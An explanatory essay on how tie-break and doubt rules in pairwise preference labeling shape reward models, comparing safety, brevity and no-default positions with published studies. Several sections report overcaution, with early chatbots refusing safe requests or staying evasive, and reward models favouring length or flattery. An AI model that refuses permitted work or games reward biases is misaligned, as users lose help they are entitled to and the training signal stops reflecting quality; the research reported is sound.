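# Default rules for ties and doubt in pairwise preference labeling

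## How a choice between two answers becomes a reward, and where default rules enter

In pairwise preference labeling, a rater (a person or an AI model) compares two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. Developers collect many thousands of these records and use them to train AI chatbots toward the kind of answer raters choose.

A default rule determines the label when the two answers look equally good (a tie) or when the rater can't tell which is better (doubt). The rule can be an explicit instruction, such as "if unsure, choose the safer answer", or part of the rating scale or of how engineers process the data afterwards. The usual candidates for the default are the safer, shorter or more hedged answer, but there is also a case for having no default.

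### From a comparison to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in unusual detail for InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them four to nine answers to each prompt, and asked them to rank the answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single numerical score for any prompt and answer.

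In the next stage, the chatbot writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point limits how far it can change to raise its score. Raters take no part in this stage, and the roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. The reward model has to generalize from the raters' choices to answers they never compared, and any consistent bias in those choices carries over to the new answers.

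The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on this kind of training, derives it from the assumption that each answer has some positive strength p, and that answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability p1 / (p1 + p2). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives

P(1 beats 2) = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

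Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five points to both changes nothing. A gap of zero means a 50 percent win rate, a gap of 1.0 means 73 percent, and a gap of 2.0 means 88 percent. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and for each labeled pair it tries to reduce the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0, it predicts that A wins 73 percent of the time. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes almost three times as hard to narrow the gap.

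The loss has no term for the rater's reason. A label that records a strong preference and a label that a rater produced by applying a tie-break rule enter the formula in the same form. Take 100 pairs in which raters see no difference in quality, and in which one answer is always shorter. If the raters toss a coin, each kind of answer wins about 50 times and the best-fitting gap is zero. If an instruction to prefer brevity leads them to pick the shorter answer 73 times, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), or about 1.0. The reward model now awards a full point for being short, though no rater thought the short answers were better. (This assumes that length is the only feature separating the answers; in a real dataset other pairs would pull with it or against it.)

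The Bradley-Terry formula also doesn't allow ties, since one answer must win. An extension by Rao and Kupper adds a separate probability for ties, but most reward models don't use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the modest case that Bradley-Terry yields a simple loss, even if it doesn't fully capture why preferences vary.

### What "in doubt" covers

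An instruction that begins "when in doubt" runs together situations that have little in common apart from the rater's hesitation.

The answers may be equally good. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. Ten reward models trained on the dataset scored the two answers an average of 0.0027 apart, which under Bradley-Terry is a win rate of 50.07 percent. The dataset still lists one as chosen and the other as rejected because its format allowed no other label, though the user loses almost nothing whichever answer the rater picks.

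A rater may also lack the knowledge to judge. If two answers give different figures for a tax allowance, one may well be right, but a rater who has never dealt with the allowance cannot tell which. More time, a search engine or an expert could provide the correct figure, whereas a default rule substitutes a guess.

The criteria may also conflict, as when one answer is more useful and the other is less likely to do harm. More knowledge may not resolve this, because the rater has to decide how much each criterion counts. For such conflicts, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same pair could therefore get opposite labels even if nobody's opinion of the two answers had changed. Developers can also fix an order of criteria in advance. In *Building Legal Reward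 Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the first criterion on which two answers differ decides the pair, and where the supplied documents cannot answer the question, declining to answer is preferred to attempting it.

Research on human choice makes similar distinctions. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) separates indecision between options that seem too similar from indecision between options that each have good and bad attributes. It also includes a case chatbot raters will recognize, where neither option is good enough to win. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict and cites interviews and earlier studies in which participants reported indecision without prompting. This is some evidence that raters could say why they can't choose if the form had a place for it.

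Few annotation forms record why a rater has no preference. The guide in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) comes close, with "Tie" for equally good answers and a separate label, "Both bad / cannot judge". But a rater who lacks knowledge and a rater who finds both answers wrong still tick the same box. It is no easier to infer the reason from the scores. Liu and colleagues' list of near-zero gaps includes a pair of answers about *Oliver Twist* with an average gap of 0.0. One answer lists themes of the book, while the other wanders into a reflection on poverty. The answers are so different that the zero may well hide a disagreement about what matters in an answer.

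### Where a default can sit

Default rules enter most visibly through written instructions. Under the guide in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, raters judge mainly on correctness and consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers are otherwise tied. This default is incomplete because it includes length as a tie-breaker without specifying whether the shorter or the longer answer should win.

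A rating scale can also set a default rule without any wording. Lambert's book chapter *Preference Data* contrasts a five-point scale that has "tie" in the middle with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used in early work. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater must pick a winner for every pair, which is a forced choice. The rater can still signal a weak preference by choosing a point near the center, but developers commonly reduce the scale to a binary label before training the reward model, which removes the difference between a reluctant choice and an emphatic one.

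Engineers can also apply a default after the raters have finished, by filtering or converting the labels. Ouyang and colleagues let raters mark ties, then dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* started with 3,600 comparisons, discarded the ties, and kept 1,220 pairs, about a third. Engineers can instead keep a tie as a half label, which sets a training target of 50 percent for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does something similar when it counts votes on a pair, treating each tie as half a vote for each answer.

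Dropping a tied pair and giving it a half label affect the scores differently. A half label gives the smallest loss when the two scores are equal, so training on it pulls them together. A dropped pair has no effect on training, so the reward model scores its two answers by what it learned from the clear cases. If longer answers won most of the clear cases, the longer answer in a dropped tie will probably score higher too.

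The last place a default can enter, and the easiest to overlook, is where the instructions give no rule. If the form still requires a winner, the rater falls back on habit. Lambert's chapter names several habits that show up in preference data, including a liking for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that flatter the user or agree with the user's stated beliefs. He observes that developers often would not think to mention such habits in the labeling criteria. Liu and colleagues assume in their mathematics that raters who must break a tie pick each answer with equal probability. If that held, the missing rule would add noise to the data without favoring any kind of answer. A habit shared among raters would break the assumption and act much like a written rule that nobody chose.

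Outsiders can rarely check which of these a given laboratory uses. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that labs normally keep their detailed rater instructions private, and that OpenAI's release of the InstructGPT instructions was one of the first exceptions.

### When the rater is an AI model

Many labels now come from AI models that read a prompt containing the two answers and a set of instructions. Lambert reports that teams new to this kind of training often use AI feedback instead of human data, because human data is slow and expensive to collect. He adds that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

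These prompts contain the same defaults, often in blunter wording. *CARE* (2026) includes a template that requires an AI judge to rate a pair with an integer from 0 to 6, excluding the midpoint, 3. If the answers are very close, the judge must output 2 for a slight preference for answer A or 4 for a slight preference for answer B. The template lists five criteria, including accuracy, safety and tone, but no rule for choosing between 2 and 4 when those criteria do not separate the answers. By contrast, a template in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lets the judge declare a tie and instructs it to ignore the answers' length.

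Dozens of human raters may read a default rule differently, forget it or ignore it. When a model is the judge, the rule can be written into its prompt, which is present at every comparison. This makes the rule easier to inspect and change, provided the prompt is public, but a badly chosen sentence can affect the whole dataset.

### The positions and where they part

Four positions recur on what the default should be.

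- Choose the safer answer, because mistakenly rewarding a harmful answer costs more than mistakenly rewarding a cautious one.
- Choose the shorter answer, because extra words that add nothing waste the reader's time, and because raters left alone tend to favor length.
- Choose the hedged answer, meaning one that states uncertainty, lists several views or declines to take a side, because a rater who cannot tell which claim is right should not reward confidence.
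- Set no default and let raters record the tie or the doubt, because a label should carry only what the rater actually judged.

Someone can hold more than one of these positions, such as favoring safety on medical questions and brevity elsewhere. The disagreements are mostly about three questions of fact and interpretation.

A tie-break rule is easiest to justify if it leaves every real preference alone, but the border between a tie and a slight preference is not sharp. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated earlier judgments on identical pairs after three days and favored the same answer in only 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments were inconsistent enough that the researchers left them out when testing models. This is a small sample from one task, but if slight preferences are this unstable, a rater with a tie-break rule in mind could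 easily label some of them as ties.

Another question is how much a default affects reward models on contested topics, where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unsettled. Raters have more reason for doubt on these topics than on a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, so a default could decide a larger share of the labels. A default preference for safe or hedged answers could also train the reward model to favor answers that avoid the question.

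It is unclear whether any default is neutral. A coin toss and a half label favor neither answer on the tied pair itself. Dropping the pair seems to favor neither as well, but the two answers' scores then come from the preferences raters expressed on other pairs.

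## The case for choosing the safer answer when in doubt

The main argument for a safety default is that the two possible mistakes do different amounts of damage. A chatbot that hands over working malware can hurt many people, while one that refuses a harmless question usually wastes a minute of one person's time. A rater who can't tell which mistake they are more likely to make should therefore risk the less harmful one.

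### Unequal costs

Suppose a rater compares a full answer with a cautious one, and thinks there is a chance p that the full answer is harmful. Let a needless refusal cost 1 and a harmful answer cost C. Choosing the full answer has an expected cost of p × C. Choosing the cautious answer costs something only if the full answer was harmless after all, so its expected cost is 1 − p. The cautious answer is the better choice when

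p × C > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (C + 1).

If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, a rater should choose the cautious answer whenever the probability that the full answer is harmful exceeds 1/51, or just under 2 percent. A rater who is 95 percent sure that the full answer is fine should therefore choose the cautious one. The threshold rises to 9 percent at a ratio of 10 and to 50 percent at a ratio of 1, where the rater chooses the cautious answer only if the full answer seems more likely to be harmful than fine.

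This argument applies when a labeler is in doubt or when criteria conflict. It does little to resolve a tie, because two answers that look equally good in every respect also look equally safe.

The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and the harm from a refusal also varies. Someone who asks whether two medicines are dangerous together may be harmed if the chatbot declines to answer. If that refusal has a weight of 10 and a harmful answer still has a weight of 50, the threshold is 10/60, or about 17 percent. Refusals can do the most harm on medical and self-harm questions, where the safety default looks most natural.

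Another problem is that the label doesn't record p. If 100 pairs each have a full answer with a 3 percent chance of being harmful, raters who apply the 2 percent threshold choose the cautious answer all 100 times, though about 97 of the full answers would have been harmless. The reward model gets the same labels as it would if all 100 full answers were harmful, so it can't learn that the risk was small.

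Developers could instead leave the labels alone and adjust the reward to reflect that some errors are worse than others. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) suggest this in a footnote to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their paper on an early Anthropic assistant. They used the reward model's score directly as the reward but conceded that they had no good reason to do so. They expected that penalizing bad behavior more heavily might improve the assistant's worst answers, though they didn't try it. Someone can therefore fully accept that some errors are worse than others and still not want raters to account for this in their labels.

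### Agreement between raters and legal exposure

A shared default should also make labels more consistent. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of a sample of about 320 comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Labels on doubtful pairs seem to be the noisiest. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked raters to choose an answer and then grade how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/ unsure". On safety comparisons, Meta's safety reward model predicted the rater's choice 94.3 percent of the time in the top grade and 55.3 percent in the bottom one. If every unsure rater had picked the safer answer, the bottom-grade labels would probably have been easier to predict, provided they agreed on which answer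 was safer.

But raters can agree and still be wrong. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which people ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some of them favored answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Mu and colleagues cite this as an example of raters falling back on personal biases when instructions are too thin. A default of "choose the safer answer" wouldn't have helped, because the answer with the hotline number looked safer.

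Arbitration can also make labels consistent. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Georgetown University research center's translation of a draft Chinese standard from April 2024, includes a procedure for disputed labels. A reviewer passes the item to an arbitrator, who makes and records the final decision, and nobody may hold more than one of these roles on the same task. This is slower than a default rule, but someone looks at the pair again.

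The legal argument again compares the harm from each kind of error, this time to the developer. A person hurt by a harmful answer may sue, and a regulator may take an interest, but a person who received a needless refusal will rarely have much of a legal claim. A written default also gives the developer something to show an auditor. The Chinese draft tends toward this approach. It requires separate labeling rules for safety data and recommends that safety make up at least 30 percent of the annotation for fine-tuning.

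But an answer that is safer for the developer may not be safer for the user. CSET points out that "safety" in the Chinese draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Under that definition, a rater who defaults to the safer answer would choose an empty answer about politics over a truthful one. Most rater instructions are private, so outsiders can't tell how much legal worries influence them.

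### What developers have told raters

Meta's treatment of the Llama 2 safety data is stronger than a tie-break rule. Raters wrote prompts designed to provoke unsafe behavior, compared the answers, and chose the safest according to a set of guidelines. Meta also recorded whether each answer was safe and sorted the pairs into three bins:

| Chosen answer | Other answer | Share of safety data |
|---|---|---|
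| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

Meta left out every pair in which the rater chose an unsafe answer over a safe one, citing a belief that "safer responses will also be better/preferred by humans". A tie-break rule applies when the rater has no preference, but this filter discards a preference the rater has already expressed, however confident the rater was. The shares reported for the three remaining kinds of pair add up to 100 percent, so they cover only the filtered data and can't be used to work out how often raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

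The filter's direct reach was fairly small. In the 82 percent of pairs where both answers were safe or both were unsafe, it had nothing to act on. Meta also trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, although some safety data went into the helpfulness model too. And it added a margin m to the usual loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

The margin is large when the rater saw a clear difference and small when the rater could barely choose, so an unsure choice pushes the two scores apart less than a confident one. This is a sensible precaution whichever default is used.

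More recent rules for comparing answers also put safety first, but they don't always cover what to do when in doubt. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) lists more than 50 of them, including one to accept the answer that "significantly reduces risk or harm to all involved" and another to accept the one that encourages informed and rational decisions. These are criteria for judging a pair, not quite defaults. They can also conflict, which leaves the rater still in doubt. For example, a frank answer about the dangers of a recreational drug may help the user make an informed decision, while a refusal may look less risky.

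Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page safety document that Surge AI, which supplies human raters to AI developers, had left accessible online. The document was last updated in July 2024. According to the introduction, most of the changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. Workers who found themselves marking an answer unsafe when they personally thought it was fine were told that they "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it".

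That is close to the opposite of a safety default, because it favors the worker's sense that an answer is acceptable and treats an urge to mark it unsafe as a likely mistake. But the advice is about whether a single answer is safe, and the passages that Inc. quotes contain no rule for choosing between two answers.

The same document was much stricter on some subjects. It prohibited all medical advice and told workers to use a disclaimer referring the user to a healthcare professional. Under its rules on crime, a chatbot should refuse the question "how do I break into an office building?" but could give a general explanation if the user asked how people do it. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, so it is weak evidence of what any developer's raters were doing in 2025. But it shows that one set of guidelines can encourage caution on some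 subjects and discourage it on others.

### How safety labels came to reward evasion

The best-documented objection to a safety default comes from Anthropic's early data. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant into bad behavior and then chose the more harmful of two answers. The researchers trained the reward model to prefer the other answer. They collected about 44,000 of these comparisons without asking whether the less harmful answer was useful.

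Bai and colleagues thought an evasive answer like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on the hostile prompts under that test. The assistant only had to learn to recognize harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Many of their early models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

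Raters always picked the worse answer and the conversation continued from it, so the data also contained many examples of what to avoid but few of how to handle a harmful request well. The researchers had hoped for an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

Later in the same year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced their earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers whose labels had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. The assistant often refused controversial questions, and once it had received an objectionable question, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

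This evidence is about a labeling criterion, not a default for cases of doubt. Anthropic asked raters which answer was more harmful in every harmlessness comparison and dropped the pairs in which they expressed only the weakest preference, so no tie-break rule caused the evasion. A default that applied only in doubt would affect fewer labels, but it would also push them toward refusals, because a refusal nearly always contains less that could do harm.

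Experiments at OpenAI show that a small share of safety labels can make a chatbot refuse too much. Mu and colleagues gave experienced raters detailed guidelines on which requests a chatbot should refuse and how. The resulting safety comparisons made up about 1 percent of the reward model's data. The first chatbot they trained this way earned a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation set.

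The cause was an unintended imbalance. Only a third of the data on safe requests included a low-rated refusal, so refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. To correct this, the researchers added low-rated refusals to the comparisons for safe requests and trained again. They then had people evaluate three chatbots on 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a refusal.

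| Training data | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Even after the repair, human safety labels raised the rate of needless refusal from about 2 percent to 15 percent. The rate depends heavily on the requests. The same chatbot refused 4.5 percent of 198 safe prompts from XSTest, a public test that uses alarming wording such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

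Meta found an even wider spread, with false refusals on about 0.05 percent of ordinary helpfulness prompts and a far larger share of 210 borderline prompts, one of which asked for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Adding safety data raised the rate on both sets, but the average helpfulness score stayed level, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the change. All these figures are good evidence of how safety labels can cause refusals, but they describe models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't reliably indicate how often a chatbot refuses safe requests in 2026.

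OpenAI's results are less damaging to the safety default than the refusal rates suggest if a harmful answer is treated as worse than a needless refusal. The chatbot trained on human safety labels refused about 35 more safe requests than the one trained with rule-based rewards, but it also produced about 10 fewer answers with disallowed content, if the percentages in the table cover all 353 answers. If one harmful answer is as bad as 50 refusals, avoiding those 10 answers makes up for 500 refusals, far more than the 35 extra ones. The more cautious chatbot does worse overall only if a harmful answer is less than about four times as bad as a refusal.

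The test had four safe requests for every unsafe one. A chatbot in ordinary use may see a very different mix, which could overturn this conclusion. If all the disallowed content came in reply to unsafe requests, the more cautious chatbot would do worse once safe borderline requests outnumbered unsafe ones by about 56 to one.

"Disallowed" also covered very different harms. Mu and colleagues' example policy called for a flat refusal in response to both a request for malware and the remark "American people are so dumb". A ratio of 50 may be too low for the malware request and is hard to defend for the insult.

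### Narrower defaults and penalties for evasion

Supporters of a safety default can answer by limiting it to severe harms. This limit follows from the formula, since the threshold is low only where C is high. A rater unsure about instructions for a weapon would choose the safer answer even if the chance of harm were small. A rater unsure whether a joke is in poor taste might judge a tasteless joke to be twice as bad as a needless refusal, and would then choose the safer answer only if the chance of poor taste were at least 33 percent.

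I think this is the right form for the rule to take, but it doesn't dispose of the objection.

Severity can be unclear because much the same information could help a burglar and a novelist, as Surge's two questions about office buildings show. Refusals can also spread beyond the cases that prompted them, as they did in OpenAI's first chatbot. A narrow default to the safer answer therefore needs examples in which a useful answer is preferred to a refusal.

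The other reply is to penalize evasion. Mu and colleagues did so with rule-based rewards. They had an AI grader check each answer against simple statements, such as whether it refuses or judges the user, and added a weighted sum of the results to the reward model's score during training. When they applied this to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety labels, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points in a mid-sized chatbot. The improvement may come with some loss of safety. In the table above, the chatbot with rule-based rewards scored 2.7 points lower on safety than the one trained on human safety labels.

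A penalty for evasiveness is harder to apply through raters. Anthropic later told evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which works when the rater is confident that both are harmless. A rater who doubts that the fuller answer is harmless can't apply this rule. If the instructions also say to choose the safer answer when in doubt, the rater will choose the refusal in exactly the cases where the penalty was supposed to help.

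Mu and colleagues avoided this conflict by sorting the requests before anyone judged the answers. If a request belonged to a category that the chatbot should answer, a refusal ranked low however cautious it looked. This leaves some doubt about how to sort the requests, but less than there was about the answers. Human labelers agreed with the automatic system on 85 percent of the requests it marked as ones to answer.

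Developers could also keep the safety default but weaken the label it produces. Bai and colleagues tried something similar in the *Constitutional AI* experiments. When their AI judge reasoned step by step, it tended to end up almost certain that one answer was less harmful. Limiting its labels to between 40 and 60 percent gave better results, and without the limit the chatbot learned more extreme responses. If a doubtful safety choice were recorded as 60 percent, training would move the reward model toward a score gap of log(60/40), or about 0.4 points, whereas recording it as an ordinary win would keep widening the gap however large it became.

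## The case for choosing the shorter answer when two are equal

Length nearly always settles a true tie, which a safety default rarely does. If a 200-word answer and a 300-word answer are equally useful, the extra 100 words take time to read without helping the reader. In *PRIMEAPE*, a set of answer pairs in seven languages (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the paired answers differ by about 91 words on average. At 240 words a minute, that is 23 seconds of reading, or more than 6,000 hours over a million answers.

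The argument for choosing the shorter answer doesn't carry over to doubt. If a rater can't tell which of two tax figures is right, counting words won't help. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked several chatbots how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Most replied in one short sentence that there are two. The only correct answer was much longer because it spelled the word out letter by letter. A rater who chose the shorter answer when in doubt would have picked a wrong one.

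Supporters also argue that the rule corrects a known bias. If raters tend to choose longer answers when they have no such rule, choosing the shorter one in ties should make the labels more balanced.

### How much raters and reward models favor length

Longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, according to Singhal and colleagues (cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). A reward model trained on such data can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

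Mikhailov and colleagues compared people with AI judges on the same 2,205 pairs of answers. Annotators could choose either answer or record a tie, and twelve AI judges then saw each pair in both orders. After an adjustment for ties, people favored the longer answer in 60.2 percent of comparisons and the judges in 64.9 percent. On overall quality, judges and people favored the longer answer at almost the same rate when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long, the judges favored it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

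The most relevant finding for a tie-break rule is that an AI judge picked the longer answer in 68.7 percent of the pairs that a person called a tie but the judge did not. Some of those pairs may not have been equal, since only one annotator labeled each pair before a reviewer checked it. Longer answers also tend to differ in content from shorter ones, so the study can't show whether the judge preferred the length or the content.

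The judges also varied a lot. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 2.8 points more. On the English pairs, GPT-5 favored longer answers 4.4 points less than people did. All twelve judges date from 2025 or earlier.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges in medicine, also found that among answers to the same question, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote it and where it appeared. In multi-turn conversations, the difference was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. These are associations, and a longer medical answer may well deserve its higher rank if it covers more of what the patient needs to know.

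Scoring answers against a checklist can still favor longer ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study in which 90.2 percent of the checklist weight went to items that required an answer to contain something. Longer answers met more of these items, but length was not linked to meeting items that required an answer to avoid something.

But some reward models now have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on grade-school math, where researchers can pad a solution without making it less correct. An older model gave the wordier solutions higher scores, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalize them. Choosing the shorter answer by default would make that overcorrection worse. Saving readers' time would still be a reason for the default, but countering a bias toward length would not.

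Even where raters favor longer answers, a tie-break rule can correct only a small part of that preference. In *PRIMEAPE*, people favored the longer answer in 67.8 percent of judgments on overall quality and recorded ties in 13.8 percent. If the 67.8 percent figure counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, giving every tie to the shorter answer would lower the longer answers' share to roughly 61 percent. Most of the preference for length comes from pairs where the annotator chose a winner, and a tie-break rule doesn't change those labels. The rule would have even less effect on AI judges, which declared ties far less often than people did.

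### Published instructions that name brevity

Few published instructions use brevity as a tie-breaker. The clearest example is the guide that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA gave to human raters. Raters who consider two answers "tied in all other aspects" should "prefer the shorter answer". If the lengths are also the same, which the guide calls unlikely, raters use their own judgment.

Raters apply the rule last, after considering whether each answer follows the instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Clarity already includes a penalty for unnecessary words, so length can count against an answer before the tie-break. The form has six grades of preference and no tie option, though raters can reject both answers as invalid. Raters record a choice made on length alone as "slightly better", the weakest grade.

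Choosing the shorter answer in a tie can still add training examples that favor brevity, because it keeps pairs that would usually be dropped if raters guessed. Three to five people rated each pair. NVIDIA averaged the three most similar ratings and dropped the pair if the result rounded to zero. If a pair has exactly three raters, and all of them see a tie and follow the rule, they all mark the shorter answer as slightly better and the pair stays in. If they guess instead, they agree only one time in four. Otherwise they split two to one, the average rounds to zero, and the pair is dropped.

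NVIDIA's best-performing loss function limited the effect of these examples by multiplying the usual loss by the strength of the preference:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

A pair decided by brevity therefore has a third of the weight of a pair with a clear winner. About a third of all pairs were graded as slight preferences, but the grade doesn't show how many of those were decided by length. The raters also wrote a justification for each choice, so a researcher could look for justifications that mention only length.

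The chatbots that NVIDIA trained with this data did not all become brief:

| Training method | Mean answer length (characters) | AlpacaEval score, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,729 | 38.1 |
| DPO | 1,515 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 1,843 | 43.8 |
| REINFORCE | 2,200 | 57.6 |

DPO trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected answers, and it made the answers 12 percent shorter. PPO and REINFORCE train the chatbot to raise a reward model's score, and REINFORCE made the answers 27 percent longer. Wang and colleagues think the extra text was useful because the chatbot did well on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge to compare answers and adjusts the scores for length. They did not test the tie-break rule on its own, and their reward model was also trained on separate helpfulness ratings. The rule's effect on length is therefore unknown, but the REINFORCE result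 shows that including the rule in the guide does not guarantee short answers.

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) contains a prompt for AI judges with a similar rule. If two answers are "nearly equal", the judge must choose the one that is "more concise and directly tailored to the instruction". "Nearly equal" is a looser condition than a tie, so this wording lets brevity override a slight preference.

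Other published instructions omit the rule. The guide for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, lets human raters mark two answers as the same, and its AI judge has a similar option. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives six prompts for AI raters, none of which uses length to break ties. The raters score answers from 0 to 9, and *AIR* recommends training on pairs whose scores are two or three points apart. This method leaves ties out of the training data, so it needs no rule for breaking them.

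He and colleagues also found little benefit in longer instructions. Chatbots trained on labels from a basic pairwise prompt averaged 41.5 across several benchmarks, compared with 41.3 when the prompt included scoring guidelines and 40.3 with the most detailed prompt, which had a checklist for each task. None of the added text was a tie-break rule, so this is only weak evidence against adding one.

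The audit guide in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* is more cautious. Raters consider length and other matters of form only when two answers are otherwise tied. Because some questions come with a misleading hint, the answers must be tied on both correctness and how well they handled the hint. Even then, raters may record a tie instead of choosing on form. They recorded ties for 36.5 percent of 1,500 pairs, which suggests that many raters saw no need to let form decide. Each tie counted as half a win for each side.

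This guide was used to check an automatic scoring system, so it produced no training data for a reward model. Its raters could also establish fairly easily that two answers were equally correct, because they had the correct answer in front of them, which raters of answers on contested topics do not have.

### What the shorter answer may leave out

Suppose a user asks whether cities should ban short-term holiday rentals. One answer explains in 90 words that a ban could free up homes for residents. The other makes the same point and adds 70 words about homeowners who depend on the income and the uncertain effect on rents. A rater who cares mostly about housing supply may think both make the case equally well, and would then choose the one-sided answer under the brevity rule.

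The rater can see the omission by comparing the two answers, but it is harder to decide whether the extra 70 words are substance or padding. A rater who knows that ties go to the shorter answer can easily avoid that decision by calling a tie. Some raters may also dislike stated uncertainty and see a caveat as padding.

NVIDIA's guide offers some protection because it treats an incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one and ranks correctness well above length. A rater who sees the missing viewpoint as a gap should therefore never reach the tie-break. But the guide also penalizes irrelevant extra information and leaves raters to decide whether the viewpoint is needed or irrelevant, so two raters could follow it faithfully and choose different answers about holiday rentals.

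More information does not always make an answer better, though. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that AI judges comparing answers to questions about images tend to favor the more informative answer, which is usually longer, even when it is wrong. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32 percent of pairs, the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to just above chance. A brevity tie-break would not have fixed this, because it applies only when a judge rates two answers as equal, and these errors occur when a judge prefers the wrong answer.

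A safer version of the rule would have raters note what the longer answer adds before they declare a tie. If it adds only repetition, pleasantries or detail the user didn't ask for, they would choose the shorter answer. If it adds a second viewpoint, a caveat or a source, they would judge whether the addition is worth the space. This would take more time per pair and leave fewer ties to settle by length. There seems to be no published test of such a rule, or of how often a plain brevity tie-break removes viewpoints on contested topics.

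### Correcting for length after labeling

Developers can also leave the raters alone and remove the effect of length statistically. In its simplest form, the correction adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(1 beats 2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2 + b × (length1 − length2)).

Training estimates b along with the scores. If raters favor longer answers for reasons the scores don't capture, b is positive. The developer then drops the length term and uses only r1 and r2 as rewards. This correction applies to every pair, including those where length swayed a rater who saw no tie. It also keeps the original labels, so the developer can change the correction later without paying for new ones. A preference for brevity is much harder to remove once raters have built it into the labels.

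The weakness is that the formula doesn't show why longer answers won. Suppose that in 100 pairs, one answer is always 100 words longer, and the longer answer wins 65 times. Perhaps raters slightly prefer longer answers. Or perhaps the longer answer contains something useful in 30 pairs and wins all of them, while the other 70 pairs split evenly. If length is the model's only feature, both cases give the same estimate, an advantage of log(65/35), or about 0.6 points, for the extra 100 words. Removing that advantage corrects a bias in the first case but discards a judgment about content in the second.

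*Reward Bias Substitution* reports 2025 results from Bu and colleagues, who tried to correct for length bias by balancing the training data by length or by giving the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Both corrections weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model less accurate overall. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer, and a brevity rule would be risky on those prompts too.

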